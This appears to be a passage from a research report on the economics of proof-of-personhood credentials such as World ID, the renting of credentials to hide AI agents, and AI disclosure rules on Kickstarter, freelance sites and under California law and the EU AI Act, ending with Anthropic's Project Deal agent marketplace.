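Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, applied this idea to AI. A personhood credential is a form of proof of personhood that shows its holder is a person and reveals nothing else about them. It works in five steps:

1. A person gives an issuer, such as a government or a company, some evidence that depends on being physically present. They might turn up in person, or show a passport that they once had to apply for in person.
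2. The issuer checks that it has not already given this person a credential.
3. The issuer signs a credential, and the person keeps it on their phone.
4. When a website asks for proof, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof. This is a calculation that convinces the site that the phone holds a valid credential without revealing which one.
5. The phone also gives the site a pseudonym, which is always the same on that site and different on every other.

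The phone could make the pseudonym by feeding a secret number and the site's name into a function that is practically impossible to reverse. Someone who tried to open a second account on a freelance site would produce the same pseudonym, and the site could refuse the second account. The same credential would produce an unrelated pseudonym on a dating app. The two companies could not match the two pseudonyms, even if they and the issuer pooled their records.

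An issuer can sign a name without being able to recognise it later. Friedman and Resnick illustrated this with an envelope. A person writes their chosen name on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, and signs the outside. The issuer checks the signature, confirms that this person has not had a name signed before, and signs the envelope too. The carbon paper copies the issuer's signature onto the letter, which the person takes out and uses. Encryption software can do the same. If the issuer signs one envelope on Monday and sees one new name on Tuesday, it can guess whose name it is. People can avoid this by waiting a random length of time before using the name.

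Adler and colleagues said that AI in 2024 could not pass as a person offline or break the best cryptography, and they relied on both limits. The assumption about cryptography needs rechecking as AI gets better at mathematics. They also wanted credentials to expire or require a fresh check from time to time, so that stolen and sold ones stop working.

### World ID

The best-known attempt at such a credential is World ID, from World (formerly Worldcoin), a project that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded. To get the strongest version, people visit an Orb, a sphere that photographs their face and irises and turns the scan into a unique code. The project issues an ID only to people it has not enrolled before.

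World says it deletes the images after processing, according to *World launches major proof of human upgrade with Tinder and Zoom integrations*. Torpey (2026) explains in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes Before Your Next Zoom Call* that a signed copy of the face image stays on the user's phone. But a one-per-person check needs something to compare each new iris with, so something derived from the images must remain after they are deleted.

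People can also get a World ID with a selfie or a government document, and each company that uses the system decides which level of verification to require, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). These levels differ a lot in strength. Adler and colleagues warned in 2024 that AI could already produce a realistic selfie of someone holding a driving licence.

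About 17.9 million people had signed up by April 2026. Axios cites a report that roughly 1.1 million of them were in North America, which is fewer than one in 300 people there. InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома* (2026), a Ukrainian report, notes that the project had reached less than 2% of its goal of verifying a billion people.

The credential helps a market less when few people enrol. If one of the 60 humans on the job board gets a badge while 20 agents stay hidden, the $80 price for everyone else falls by only 25 cents. Buyers can't treat a missing badge as a bad sign when almost nobody has one, so the chain of disclosure that Grossman and Milgrom described barely starts. A cheaper credential may spread faster. In July 2026, Facebook began rolling out a free badge that requires only a selfie (Agarwal, 2026, *Facebook is getting a free verified badge to help spot real people*).

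### Tinder's badge

Tinder tried World ID in Japan, then extended it to the US and other markets in April 2026. The badge is optional, and Tinder receives proof that a unique person holds the account but not that person's biometric data, according to Mobile ID World's *World ID Verified-Human Badge Goes Global on Tinder* (2026). Only a World ID verified by an Orb scan qualifies, and for a limited time people who link one also get five free Boosts (Tinder, *World ID for age verification*). A Boost shows a profile up to ten times as often for 30 minutes, so five provide up to 25 hours' worth of ordinary visibility.

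The pilot made age checks faster, according to Tinder's product chief, Mark Kantor. He said in Stateful's *How Tinder Uses World ID to Fight AI Catfishing & Bots* that many users in Japan had needed more than 30 minutes to prove they were adults, and that most now took about two. He also said the badge helps remove the fear that nobody real is behind a profile, but he gave no figures for matches, complaints or fraud. The podcast belongs to Pantera Capital, which invests in World's cryptocurrency and so had little reason to press him for them.

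Tinder could test the badge's effect by hiding it from a random half of the people who see each profile, after the holder's five Boosts have run out. Comparing badge holders with other users would not isolate that effect, because the Boosts alone should bring holders more matches. The badge's effect on fraud might still be small, because Tinder's Face Check already removes many of the crudest fakes.

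### What regulators objected to

World originally gave its cryptocurrency, WLD, to people who agreed to a scan. Torpey lists several orders that followed:

| Place | Date | Order | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | May 2024 | Stop scanning | Collecting face and iris images was "unnecessary and excessive" |
| Kenya | May 2025 | Delete the biometric data collected there | WLD payments had induced people to consent |
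| Philippines | October 2025 | Cease and desist | WLD payments were an "undue influence" on consent |

Authorities in Spain, Portugal and Indonesia have also acted against the project. Adler and colleagues noted in 2024 that governments had already lifted some of their restrictions. The later rulings in Kenya and the Philippines concern how World obtained consent, and do not find that the credential fails to identify people.

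Paying people to enrol may also weaken the credential. Someone who had their eyes scanned for the money and has no use for the ID loses little by letting somebody else use it. Tinder's Boosts are a better incentive in this respect because they are useful only to people who want to use Tinder, although those people include romance scammers.

### Government IDs and people who vouch

Governments have already checked most of their citizens' identities, so they could issue credentials cheaply. Adler and colleagues suggest that a state could offer one to everyone with a tax number without being able to trace its use. Existing digital IDs often lack this privacy. Estonia's card, for example, lets people sign contracts online but is not meant to hide who is signing. Government credentials would exclude many people at first, since about 850 million worldwide have no official identification. A hostile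 government could also refuse to issue credentials to dissidents.

Other schemes rely on people vouching for one another, though a group of friends could also vouch for people they have invented. Ford and Strauss (2008) proposed "pseudonym parties", at which people meet in person and each receives one online persona. If all the parties take place at the same time, nobody can attend two. This needs no biometrics, but people must give up an afternoon, and anyone who is ill or working that day gets no persona.

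### Who pays for a badge

Suppose badges become common on the job board, and clients trust them completely, paying $100 to badge holders and $20 to everyone else. Humans can earn $70 elsewhere, so a badge is worth getting only if it costs $30 or less per job. The table compares this case with the earlier one, in which a quarter of the freelancers were hidden agents and everyone earned $80.

| Cost of the badge per job | Left from $100 | What the human does | Change from $80 |
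|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $95 | Gets the badge | $15 better off |
| $25 | $75 | Gets the badge | $5 worse off |
| $30 | $70 | Breaks even | $10 worse off |
| $40 | $60 | Leaves and earns $70 elsewhere | $10 worse off |

The badge removes the hidden agents, but it makes humans worse off if it costs them more than $20 a job. Those who pay $25 still get one, because the price without a badge is now $20.

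The cost per job is higher for people who work less. If the nearest Orb is far away, a visit might cost $300 in travel and lost pay, which is $3 a job for a freelancer who does 100 jobs but $60 for one who does five. Freelancers recover the cost only after ten jobs, and a newcomer can't know whether they will win that many. An expensive credential therefore brings back some of the burden on newcomers that a permanent identity was supposed to remove.

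### Renting a badge to an agent

An AI agent can't get a badge of its own, but its principal can rent one from a person. The agent's work earns $20 a job without a badge and $100 with one, so the principal would pay up to $80 a job in rent. The badge's owner earns $100 a job by using it for their own work and could earn $70 elsewhere, so using it gains them only $30. If they rent it out for $50 a job and work elsewhere, they end up with $120 instead of $100. The principal keeps $50 instead of $20, and the client pays $100 for work worth $20.

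A person who never wanted to freelance would accept much less for their credential. People already buy and sell MTurk worker IDs, as Litman described. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if one credential can verify many accounts, where people pass the check and then hand the accounts to AI. Bot operators already get past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots, by paying people a fraction of a cent to solve each one.

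Once people can rent out their badges, Akerlof's adverse selection problem returns among badge holders. If a badge costs a human $10 a job, humans leave when clients offer badge holders less than $80, which happens once rented badges make up more than a quarter of the total. A market with 60 humans would reach that limit with 20 rented badges. Without badges, the limit was 37.5%, because humans didn't have the $10 expense.

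When each person can get only one badge, a principal who wants to rent twenty badges must find twenty willing people. Without badges, the same principal could open twenty accounts in an afternoon. This protection works only if the site also limits how much work each account can take on, since an agent with one badge could otherwise do hundreds of jobs at once.

Issuers can make credentials harder to rent out by checking that the owner is still there. World's product for Zoom calls compares the face image from the Orb with a live selfie and with frames from the video. If all three match, a badge appears beside the person for 24 hours, though an employer can extend this to 30 days. The product became generally available to Zoom's business customers in October 2026. The check suits meetings, where the others want to confirm the owner's face. It would be less useful for freelance coding, because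 an owner could take a selfie each morning and leave an AI agent to work all day.

The threat of a ban deters some owners from renting out their badges. An owner who expects to do 100 more jobs, at a gain of $30 each, would lose $3,000 if banned. Renting out the badge for $50 a job earns them $20 more per job than working does, so a chance of about 0.7% per job of being caught is enough to deter them. The threat does not deter owners who have no plans to freelance.

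The privacy of these credentials also weakens the punishment for renting one out. Sites cannot link an owner's pseudonyms, so an owner banned from one site can rent out the same credential on another. The issuer cannot cancel the credential everywhere either, because the design prevents the issuer from tracing it.

Friedman and Resnick were more optimistic, and thought most people would be very reluctant to let others use their true identity to obtain extra names. This seems right for an ID that also gives access to the owner's bank account, but less so for one that somebody got in return for a few tokens. A credential that people need for many purposes is riskier to rent out, but it also does more harm to those who can't get one.

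### Exclusion, privacy and the power to enrol

World plans to put Orbs within about five to ten minutes of most people in San Francisco, New York and Los Angeles, and a partner has been placing them at 3,000 shops in Japan. This makes verification easier for people in those places. For everyone else, Adler and colleagues suggest using credentials for a site's extra features rather than for basic access. But an officially optional badge can still be compulsory in practice. The job board doesn't require one, but workers without it earn $20. Tinder's badge is still optional in practice, partly because so few people have it.

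The privacy objections to World concern enrolment more than use. A well-designed proof reveals nothing about a user to a site except that they are a person, which is less than a passport scan reveals. But enrolment relies on irises, which people cannot change as they would a leaked password. Sites can also still track people through their browsers, and a dishonest site could ask users to upload a passport to "renew" a credential that never required one. Adler and colleagues add that people may speak less freely if they believe a credential reveals who they are, even when it doesn't.

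Whoever runs enrolment can decide who gets to trade. Friedman and Resnick expected a single issuer to be a monopolist, because a rival could not tell who already had an identity unless the two shared records. They proposed auctioning the role to a firm that would agree to a fixed fee and regular audits. The audits matter because an issuer could create and sell credentials for people who don't exist.

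Adler and colleagues prefer to have several issuers, each of which gives a person at most one credential. Someone who distrusts either World or their government could then get a credential from the other. But if the job board accepted five issuers, each person could get five credentials, work with one and rent out the other four. The site could instead allow more than one account per credential, or accept fewer issuers, depending on how much deception it can tolerate.

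An issuer can also become less trustworthy over time. InternetUA, citing Business Insider, reports that the head of information security and the head of legal affairs and privacy left World's developer, Tools for Humanity, in the months before it announced layoffs in June 2026. Their departures aren't evidence of a problem with World ID, but people who had already enrolled cannot take back their scans.

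### Trust seals that attracted worse websites

A badge can mislead even if nobody rents or forges it, because the people who most want to look trustworthy may be the least trustworthy. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested this on the seals that websites used to display to reassure visitors. The best known came from the company TRUSTe.

Edelman compared about half a million popular sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he served on. Its software signed up at each site with a new email address and counted the junk mail that arrived. It also installed the programs that sites offered and checked them for spyware.

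| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without one | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With a privacy seal from BBBOnLine | 287 | 1.0% |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In this sample, 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had a TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. The difference remained after Edelman accounted for a site's popularity and type. It also remained among sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

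BBBOnLine, a rival, examined applicants more closely. The rate of bad sites among those it certified looks better, but it is based on only three bad sites and is not statistically distinguishable from the rate among sites without its seal. BBBOnLine also had a backlog of applicants and later closed the programme to new ones.

TRUSTe charged the sites it certified up to $7,999 a year. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003, and none led it to require a change from a member. TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful one had to change something before it was certified. That may be true, but its standards concerned privacy policies, while Edelman measured what happened to visitors. One certified site that promised free gifts led to 485 emails a week.

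If visitors had understood this, the seal would have become worthless and sites would have stopped paying for it. Edelman suggests that visitors learned slowly, so TRUSTe's honest early members gave the seal a good reputation that less honest members could later exploit. By his measure, none of TRUSTe's 61 members in July 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its members in January 2006. This comparison assumes that each site was as honest on those dates as when SiteAdvisor tested it.

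World checks that someone is a person much more strictly than TRUSTe checked websites, but it doesn't check whether that person is honest. Suppose a dating app has 900 honest daters, 20 human scammers and 80 AI personas, so 10% of its profiles are bad. A tenth of the honest daters get a badge, and so do half of the scammers, who have more to gain from looking real. The badge holders are 90 honest people and 10 scammers, so 10% of them are bad. Of the 900 profiles without a badge, 10 are scammers and 80 are AI personas, so 10% of those are bad too. The badge would guarantee that a profile belongs to a person, but profiles with a badge would be just as likely to be bad as profiles without one.

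### Vouching for an agent

A badge that only humans can use also shuts out good AI agents. On the job board, an agent whose work was worth $100 would still earn $20 without a badge. Adler and colleagues propose letting a verified person vouch for an agent. In their example, a marketplace called TradeHub, AI assistants post listings and negotiate for their owners. Each owner proves they are a person, and the site attaches that proof to the assistant without learning the owner's name. If the assistant cheats and its owner does nothing about it, the site can suspend the owner's right to vouch for any agent.

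When a person with a credential vouches for an agent, the agent gets the permanent identity that Friedman and Resnick wanted for people. If one person runs 50 agents, the site can tell that they share a principal and suspend them all at once. It can also spot a seller whose agents bid against one another to push up a price. Vouching can be voluntary, because buyers would suspect agents that nobody vouched for, as in the full-disclosure result.

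World has released AgentKit, which lets people's AI agents act with a credential backed by a human. It is also working with the software companies Okta and Vercel on ways to confirm that a person approved an AI system's actions. Singal (2026) reports in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that the tools World launched for banks in October 2026 also include agent verification.

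Someone can use a rented credential to back an agent as easily as to disguise one, so the site still needs to limit how many agents each person can run. Because the credential hides the principal's name, a client who loses money can get the agent suspended but has nobody to sue. Suspension may be enough for a $100 job, but an employer who gives an agent access to company files will want to know whose agent it is.

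## Rules that require AI to be disclosed

Disclosure rules require people who use AI to say so, unlike badges, which let honest people prove what they are. Sellers who comply tend to lose money because buyers pay less once they know AI was used.

*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), which predates ChatGPT, describes a financial services company that made sales calls to more than 6,200 customers, using either its staff or a chatbot. When customers were not told they were talking to a chatbot, it sold as much as proficient staff and four times as much as inexperienced staff. When they were told at the start of the call, purchases fell by about 80%. The same software made both sets of calls, so the disclosure alone caused the drop. A drop this large is probably not typical, because people in the laboratory games described earlier treated a known AI only somewhat worse than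 a person, and sometimes no worse.

### Kickstarter's rule

Kickstarter is a website where people called backers pledge money to games, films, gadgets and other projects that don't exist yet. Creators receive the money only if the pledges reach a target set in advance. Backers can't inspect the product, so they have to judge it largely by what the creator tells them.

On August 29, 2023, the site began requiring creators to declare whether and how they had used AI to develop, design or promote their project. These creators are people who use AI, not AI agents. Creators' answers appear on the project's page under "Use of AI". The site may suspend projects that don't declare their use of AI and ban creators who lie.

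In *How to Disclose?*, Wang and Liang (2026) studied 35,832 projects that ended between August 2022 and August 2024. They counted a project as AI-related if its title or description contained any of 132 terms, such as "machine learning" and "ChatGPT". About 15% of projects did. They measured how the gap between AI-related and other projects changed once the rule applied, allowing for differences such as category, funding target and the creator's past successes. The gap had stayed roughly constant during the year before the rule, which supports the comparison.

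After the rule, the typical AI-related project's funding fell by 39.8% and its number of backers by 23.9%, relative to other projects. Its chance of reaching its target fell by 5.7 percentage points. AI-related projects went from raising about 25% more than comparable projects to raising about 25% less.

The word search finds projects that mention AI, so the 39.8% does not exactly measure the effect of declaring AI use. Only 1,220 projects declared it. If 15% of projects after the rule were AI-related, the group numbered about 3,000, so most of them declared nothing. Some of their creators may have been hiding their use of AI. Others only mentioned the subject, and a few may have had nothing to do with it, because the search included the AI model name "Gemini", which is also a star sign.

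A second analysis compared only the projects that declared AI use with similar projects from before the rule. The declared projects raised about 63% less money and had about 47% fewer backers, a larger drop than in the first analysis. But some of the earlier projects may not have used AI, so this comparison mixes the effect of declaring AI with the effect of using it.

ChatGPT had come out nine months before the rule, and weaker creators may have been starting to use it to launch projects. If so, backers would have been right to pledge less, with or without a label. Wang and Liang measured how much money projects raised, not whether creators delivered what they promised, so the study can't show whether the declared projects were lemons.

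Backers may also have moved their money to projects without AI, which would make the gap between the two groups larger than the loss to AI-related projects. This can't explain much of the gap, though. If AI-related projects lost 40% of their funding and all of that money went to the other 85% of projects, those would have gained only about 7%.

### Better and worse ways to declare it

The wording of the declaration made a large difference. Wang and Liang used the AI model GPT-4o-mini to score most features of the statements and standard software to measure how positive the statements sounded. The table shows how much each feature mattered with the other three held constant.

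| Feature of the declaration | Money raised, compared with declarations without it |
|---|---|
| Explains precisely how the creator used AI | 2.2 times as much |
| Sounds personal and sincere | 2.0 times as much |
| Sounds very positive | 40% less |
| Shows that AI produced most of the project's output | 55% less |

When Claude Sonnet 4 did the scoring instead, the advantage of precise statements rose to 3.7 times. The advantage of sounding sincere fell to about 1.4 times and was significant only at the 10% level. Precision is therefore the safer recommendation.

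Careful creators probably write careful declarations, so the wording may not explain the whole effect. To isolate the effect of wording, Wang and Liang ran four experiments with 318 people. Each person read about a real project and its declaration, either roughly as written or rewritten by ChatGPT to reverse one feature. On a seven-point scale, willingness to pledge averaged 4.8 after a precise declaration and 3.2 after a vague one. It averaged 4.6 after a restrained declaration and 3.2 after a gushing one. The extent of AI use mattered most, with averages of 4.6 for limited use and 1.9 for heavy use.

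Participants thought that creators who relied heavily on AI were less competent. Vague or gushing statements made them suspect the creator of exaggerating what the AI could do. Each version had only about 40 readers, and nobody pledged real money, but the results match the pattern on the site.

The advantage of a careful declaration may not last, because a chatbot can write a precise, restrained and sincere-sounding one in seconds, just as it can write a tailored proposal on Freelancer.com. Kickstarter has some protection because its staff can ask for evidence when a project's use of AI is unclear.

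### Freelancers who say nothing

In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied AI disclosure among freelancers, most of whom had no clear rule to follow. They interviewed 41 freelancers, then surveyed 100 freelancers and 145 clients. About 79% of the freelancers used AI for work. The interviews revealed five habits.

| When the freelancer tells clients about AI | Freelancers |
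|---|---|
| Only if the client asks | 16 |
| Tells them, but stresses that AI only helped | 9 |
| Depends on the project or client | 8 |
| Tells them openly from the start | 5 |
| Never | 3 |

Most freelancers who kept quiet about using AI did so because they thought mentioning it would be odd, like telling a boss which program they use for email, and not because they feared the client's reaction. Many also assumed that clients already knew. In the survey, 63.5% of freelancers believed that clients could recognise AI use most of the time by looking at the work. Clients were much less sure, rating their confidence at 3.1 out of 5. The freelance sites gave them no tools for detecting AI use.

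As a result, freelancers can mislead clients without meaning to. About 26% of clients expected freelancers to mention AI without being asked, but fewer than 9% of freelancers said they would. Some freelancers knew that a client who objected could cancel the contract or demand a refund, but they thought this unlikely and the time saved worth the risk. None of those interviewed reported an open conflict with a client over AI.

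Freelancers may often have no need to keep quiet about using AI, since 78% of clients said they would allow it, while only 66% of freelancers thought they were allowed to use it. With samples of this size, that gap could be due to chance.

Hwang and colleagues then showed the clients' own AI policies to another 100 freelancers. A policy that encouraged AI made freelancers more willing to mention using it, although most clients with permissive policies thought disclosure was unnecessary. Clients who banned AI wanted to hear about any breach, but freelancers often saw the ban as a reason to keep quiet, because admitting to AI use would prove they had broken the rule. Freelancers may therefore be least likely to disclose AI use to the clients who care most about it.

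### Reading silence

The full-disclosure result implies that clients should treat silence as bad news, which would give freelancers who don't use AI a reason to say so. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this reasoning in the laboratory. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or say nothing, but could not lie. The other player then guessed the number. The guesser earned more when the guess was accurate, and the first player earned more when it was high.

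Players revealed high numbers and hid low ones, although in theory everyone with a number above 1 should reveal it. Many guessers were too trusting, so players gained by hiding low numbers. Guessers became more sceptical when they repeatedly learned what the hidden numbers had been, but clients are rarely told after a job whether AI did the work.

Even a sceptical client would learn little from a freelancer's silence about AI. Suppose 79% of freelancers use AI and 9% of those mention it without being asked. About 77% of the freelancers who say nothing would then be using AI, close to the share among all freelancers. A client who assumed that every silent freelancer used AI would be unfair to the 23% who don't.

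Those 23% can't easily defend themselves. Players in the experiment proved their number by revealing it, but a freelancer who writes "I did not use AI" is only making a claim that a dishonest freelancer could make too. An admission of AI use is easier to believe because it usually hurts the person making it.

### How large a fine would have to be

Because voluntary disclosure works so poorly, a site could try fining principals who conceal their agents. In the earlier example, where a quarter of the freelancers were hidden agents, a principal gains $60 per job by concealing an agent, the difference between $80 and $20. If the site catches 5% of hidden jobs, the fine has to exceed $60/0.05, or $1,200 per job, to deter concealment, which is 15 times the price of the work. If it catches 1%, the fine has to exceed $6,000.

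Even a fine slightly above $1,200 would not make every principal declare their agent, because each declaration raises the price of unlabelled work and so increases the gain from hiding. With 60 humans, 20 agents and a fine of $1,300, the expected fine is $65 per job, so a few principals would start to declare. Once seven have done so, unlabelled work sells for almost $86. The other 13 then gain nearly $66 per job by hiding, which is more than the expected fine, so they stay hidden. It would take a fine of nearly $1,600 to make all 20 declare.

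Large fines also make mistakes expensive. If the site wrongly fines human freelancers on one job in 100, a $1,200 fine costs them an average of $12 per job. If the price stays at $80, that leaves them $68, less than the $70 they can earn elsewhere. A fine intended to protect human freelancers could therefore drive them out, unless it also raised the price by getting enough agents to declare themselves.

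Catching more hidden agents solves both problems if the checks are accurate. If the checks caught half of hidden jobs, a $160 fine would be enough to make all the agents declare themselves, and a wrongful fine would do much less harm.

### When a platform gains from requiring disclosure

A site will probably require disclosure only if the rule increases its income. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models this choice for a site like YouTube, which keeps a share *r* of the money that content earns. In the model, human-made content costs *c* to produce and has quality 1, while AI content costs a fraction *δ* of *c* and has quality *v*.

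If viewers see an AI label, they value the content at only a fraction *f* of its quality. Some creators' audiences mind AI much more than others', so *f* ranges from 0 to 1. The site's detector catches AI content with probability *β*. When it catches a creator who hid AI use, viewers mark the content down by a further factor *k*, and the site can impose a penalty *p*. Before production costs, a creator who uses AI earns:

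- (1 − *r*) × *fv* by declaring it
- (1 − *r*) × [*β*(*fkv* − *p*) + (1 − *β*)*v*] by hiding it

Suppose AI content is as good as human content (*v* = 1), *f* and *β* are both 0.6, and *k* is 0.8. Leaving out the site's share, which is the same either way, a creator earns 0.6 by declaring AI use and about 0.69 by hiding it if there is no penalty. With a penalty above about 0.15, declaring AI use earns more than hiding it, though the creator may then prefer to stop using AI.

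Wu and colleagues find that the platform gains from a disclosure rule only when both the quality of AI content and the savings from using it are moderate. Creators keep everything they save by using AI, but the platform shares the loss when AI content puts viewers off, so creators use AI more than the platform would like. The rule discourages some of them from using it. When AI saves little, there is little overuse to prevent, and when AI content is excellent, the label drives viewers away from content they would have enjoyed.

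The platform's gain can be small and come at the creators' expense. If AI content is as good as human content and 30% cheaper to make, then with the values that Wu and colleagues use in their diagrams (*r* = 0.3, *c* = 0.5, *β* = 0.6 and *k* = 0.8), the rule cuts the share of creators who use AI from 36% to 21%, all of whom declare it. The platform's income rises by 1.6% and creators' profits fall by 4.7%. In absolute terms, creators lose more than twice what the platform gains.

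In the model, the best penalty also falls to zero once AI content is good enough. A platform that introduces a strict rule today may therefore want to drop it as AI improves.

The model leaves out the main benefit of disclosure in a lemons market. Viewers in the model take unlabelled content at face value, however much hidden AI content there is. Akerlof's buyers would discount all unlabelled content, so a rule that exposed hidden AI would raise the price of honest human work. Disclosure could therefore be worth more on a freelance site than the model implies. Freelancer.com may still not want such a rule, because it sells memberships that include an AI writing tool.

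### California's bot law

Since July 2019, California has prohibited using a bot to mislead a person in the state about the bot's artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or sale, or to influence their vote. The law defines a bot as an online account whose actions are all, or substantially all, automated. People who clearly disclose the bot are not liable, and the law puts no duty on web hosts or internet providers.

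Using an automated dating persona to trick Californians into buying in-app coins would probably break California's bot disclosure law. An account where a gig worker also makes video calls might not count as a bot, because a person does part of the work. The law doesn't cover AI-assisted people, and a prosecutor has to prove intent to deceive.

The law sets no fine, so prosecutors would have to rely on the state's unfair competition law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If each job counted as a violation, the maximum penalty would cancel the $60 gain from concealment on the job board as long as the state caught about one hidden job in 40. The state seems unlikely to catch that many when the jobs are small and online. More than seven years after the law took effect, there is no well-known case under it, and it is unclear whether anyone has ever paid a penalty.

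### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's rules apply whether or not anyone intends to deceive. Article 50 of the AI Act puts duties on providers, who develop an AI system or have it developed and offer or use it under their own name, and on deployers, who use one professionally. The European Commission interprets these duties in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. The table shows the duties most relevant to this report. Another duty covers systems that recognise emotions or sort people by their biometric data.

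| Duty | Who has it | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Make sure people know they are dealing with an AI | Providers | It is obvious, or the law authorises the system for fighting crime |
| Put a machine-readable mark on AI-made text, images, audio and video | Providers | The AI only helps with standard editing or changes little, or the law authorises it for fighting crime |
| Label deepfakes, and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployers | The law authorises the AI for fighting crime, or a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it |

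According to the European Commission, an AI agent that negotiates or makes purchases must disclose that it is an AI and whom it acts for, no later than the first interaction. In the sales experiment by Luo and colleagues, the chatbot lost fewer purchases when it disclosed that it was an AI later in the call, but a seller in the EU can't delay disclosure that way.

The first duty doesn't apply when a person uses AI to help write their own messages. A freelancer can send an AI-drafted proposal without disclosing the AI, as long as they have properly reviewed the draft. Companies can't avoid the duty just by giving a person the chance to step in. On the Chinese dating apps, gig workers chose one of three AI-written replies with a tap. A similar app in Europe would have trouble arguing that this was a proper review.

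People who use AI to improve their dating photos are exempt from the labelling duty because their use is personal. Freelancers don't get this exemption because their use is professional. But they don't have to label a proposal to one client, since it doesn't inform the public. Websites that only host other people's content have no duties under Article 50, although the European Commission encourages them to keep any marks and labels in place.

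The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed some of its deadlines. *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (Lewis Silkin, 2026), a law firm's summary, explains that nearly all of Article 50 still applied from August 2. The only delay within Article 50 was for providers of generative systems already on the market, who had until December 2 to start marking their output. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reported that this grace period has ended, so all the duties in the table apply in December 2026.

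### Fines that are too small and too large

Breaking these rules can cost a large company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is whichever is lower, so the fine does very little to deter small principals from hiding their agents. Suppose a principal builds its own agent and sells 1,000 jobs a year at $80 each. Concealment gains it $60,000, but its turnover is only $80,000, so the maximum fine is $2,400. Even if it were certain to be caught, concealment would still be more profitable than disclosure, unless authorities fined it repeatedly or used other laws, such as those against fraud.

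The first duty in the EU's rules falls on providers, so a principal who uses somebody else's agent doesn't have it. California's law instead targets the person using the bot. The EU's approach puts pressure on the companies that supply agents, which are easier to find than thousands of anonymous principals and have far more to lose. If these companies build agents that always identify themselves as AI, a principal who wants to hide one has to get around its design or build a different agent.

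Article 50 is unlikely to have produced a fine yet. National authorities enforce much of it, while the EU's AI Office is responsible for most systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company or group. Under the EU's amending regulation, the office has four months to say whether it will act on a national authority's request, so a request made on the day the duties began might not have been answered until the start of December.

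### The right to know and the cost of telling

People who want to deal with a person, such as daters and survey researchers, have the strongest claim to know when the other party is an AI. An operator who has to label an AI persona loses only the income that depended on people believing it was human.

When only the result matters, labelling an agent as AI can hurt both sides. If clients pay every labelled agent as though its work were poor, principals may withdraw the good agents, and clients lose good work at a fair price.

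A label that names the agent's principal would do less harm than one that says only "AI". Clients could look up the principal's record, ask for a refund or refuse to hire it again, so good agents could earn a better price over time. The European Commission's requirement that agents disclose whom they act for is therefore more useful. It also gives clients someone to hold responsible, unlike a credential that hides its owner's name.

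A single yes-or-no label is too crude for AI-assisted people, because it would treat someone who had AI check their spelling like someone who had it do the whole job. Hwang and colleagues propose a "disclosure ladder", which would require no disclosure for minor uses, a short note for more substantial help, and the client's approval in advance for fully automated work. Agreeing on which uses are minor is difficult. Freelancers in the study considered drafting emails minor, but clients disagreed if the emails were going to customers, so a rule would need examples as well as categories.

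Article 50 largely avoids this problem for messages because its disclosure rule depends on whether a person or an AI is doing the talking. But its machine-readable marks could still expose people who only had help from an AI. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic explained in August 2026 how it would mark Claude's text. An employer could in principle look for such marks in cover letters and reject real applicants for using a tool that the law doesn't require them to mention.

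The marks may not be reliable enough for that. Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content*, another law firm's summary, notes that the Commission has found no single technique that meets the Act's standards, so providers have to combine several. Applicants who wanted to hide their use of AI could also rewrite the letter or find a tool that leaves no mark, so an employer who relied on the marks would mostly reject people who hadn't tried to hide it.

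## Markets where AI agents trade openly

Even if disclosure works and everyone in a market knows when the other party is an AI agent, clients still can't see how good the agent is or who will put things right if it fails. On the job board, an agent with an AI label might do work worth $100 or $20. If half the labelled agents are of each kind, clients will pay $60. A capable agent that costs its principal $65 a job to run then loses money, so the principal withdraws it, just as owners of good cars withdraw theirs.

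That would be a pity. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to make deals easier to find and agree on, so small trades that aren't worth the trouble today might go ahead.

### Stronger and weaker bargaining agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in second-hand goods where AI agents did all the bargaining. Sixty-nine of the company's employees in San Francisco took part, each with $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Agents running on Claude then advertised the goods, haggled and closed deals in a Slack channel without checking with the employees. In the version that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to swap the goods.

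Anthropic ran four versions of this market at once. In two, everyone's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants did not know their agents might differ.

| Outcome | Difference when Opus acted instead of Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more |
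| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher (not statistically significant) |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 points higher (not statistically significant) |

These differences are large for a market where the median price was $12. People averaged 5.4 deals each in the real version, so the weaker agent would have cost its owner about $14 over that many deals. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, while Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

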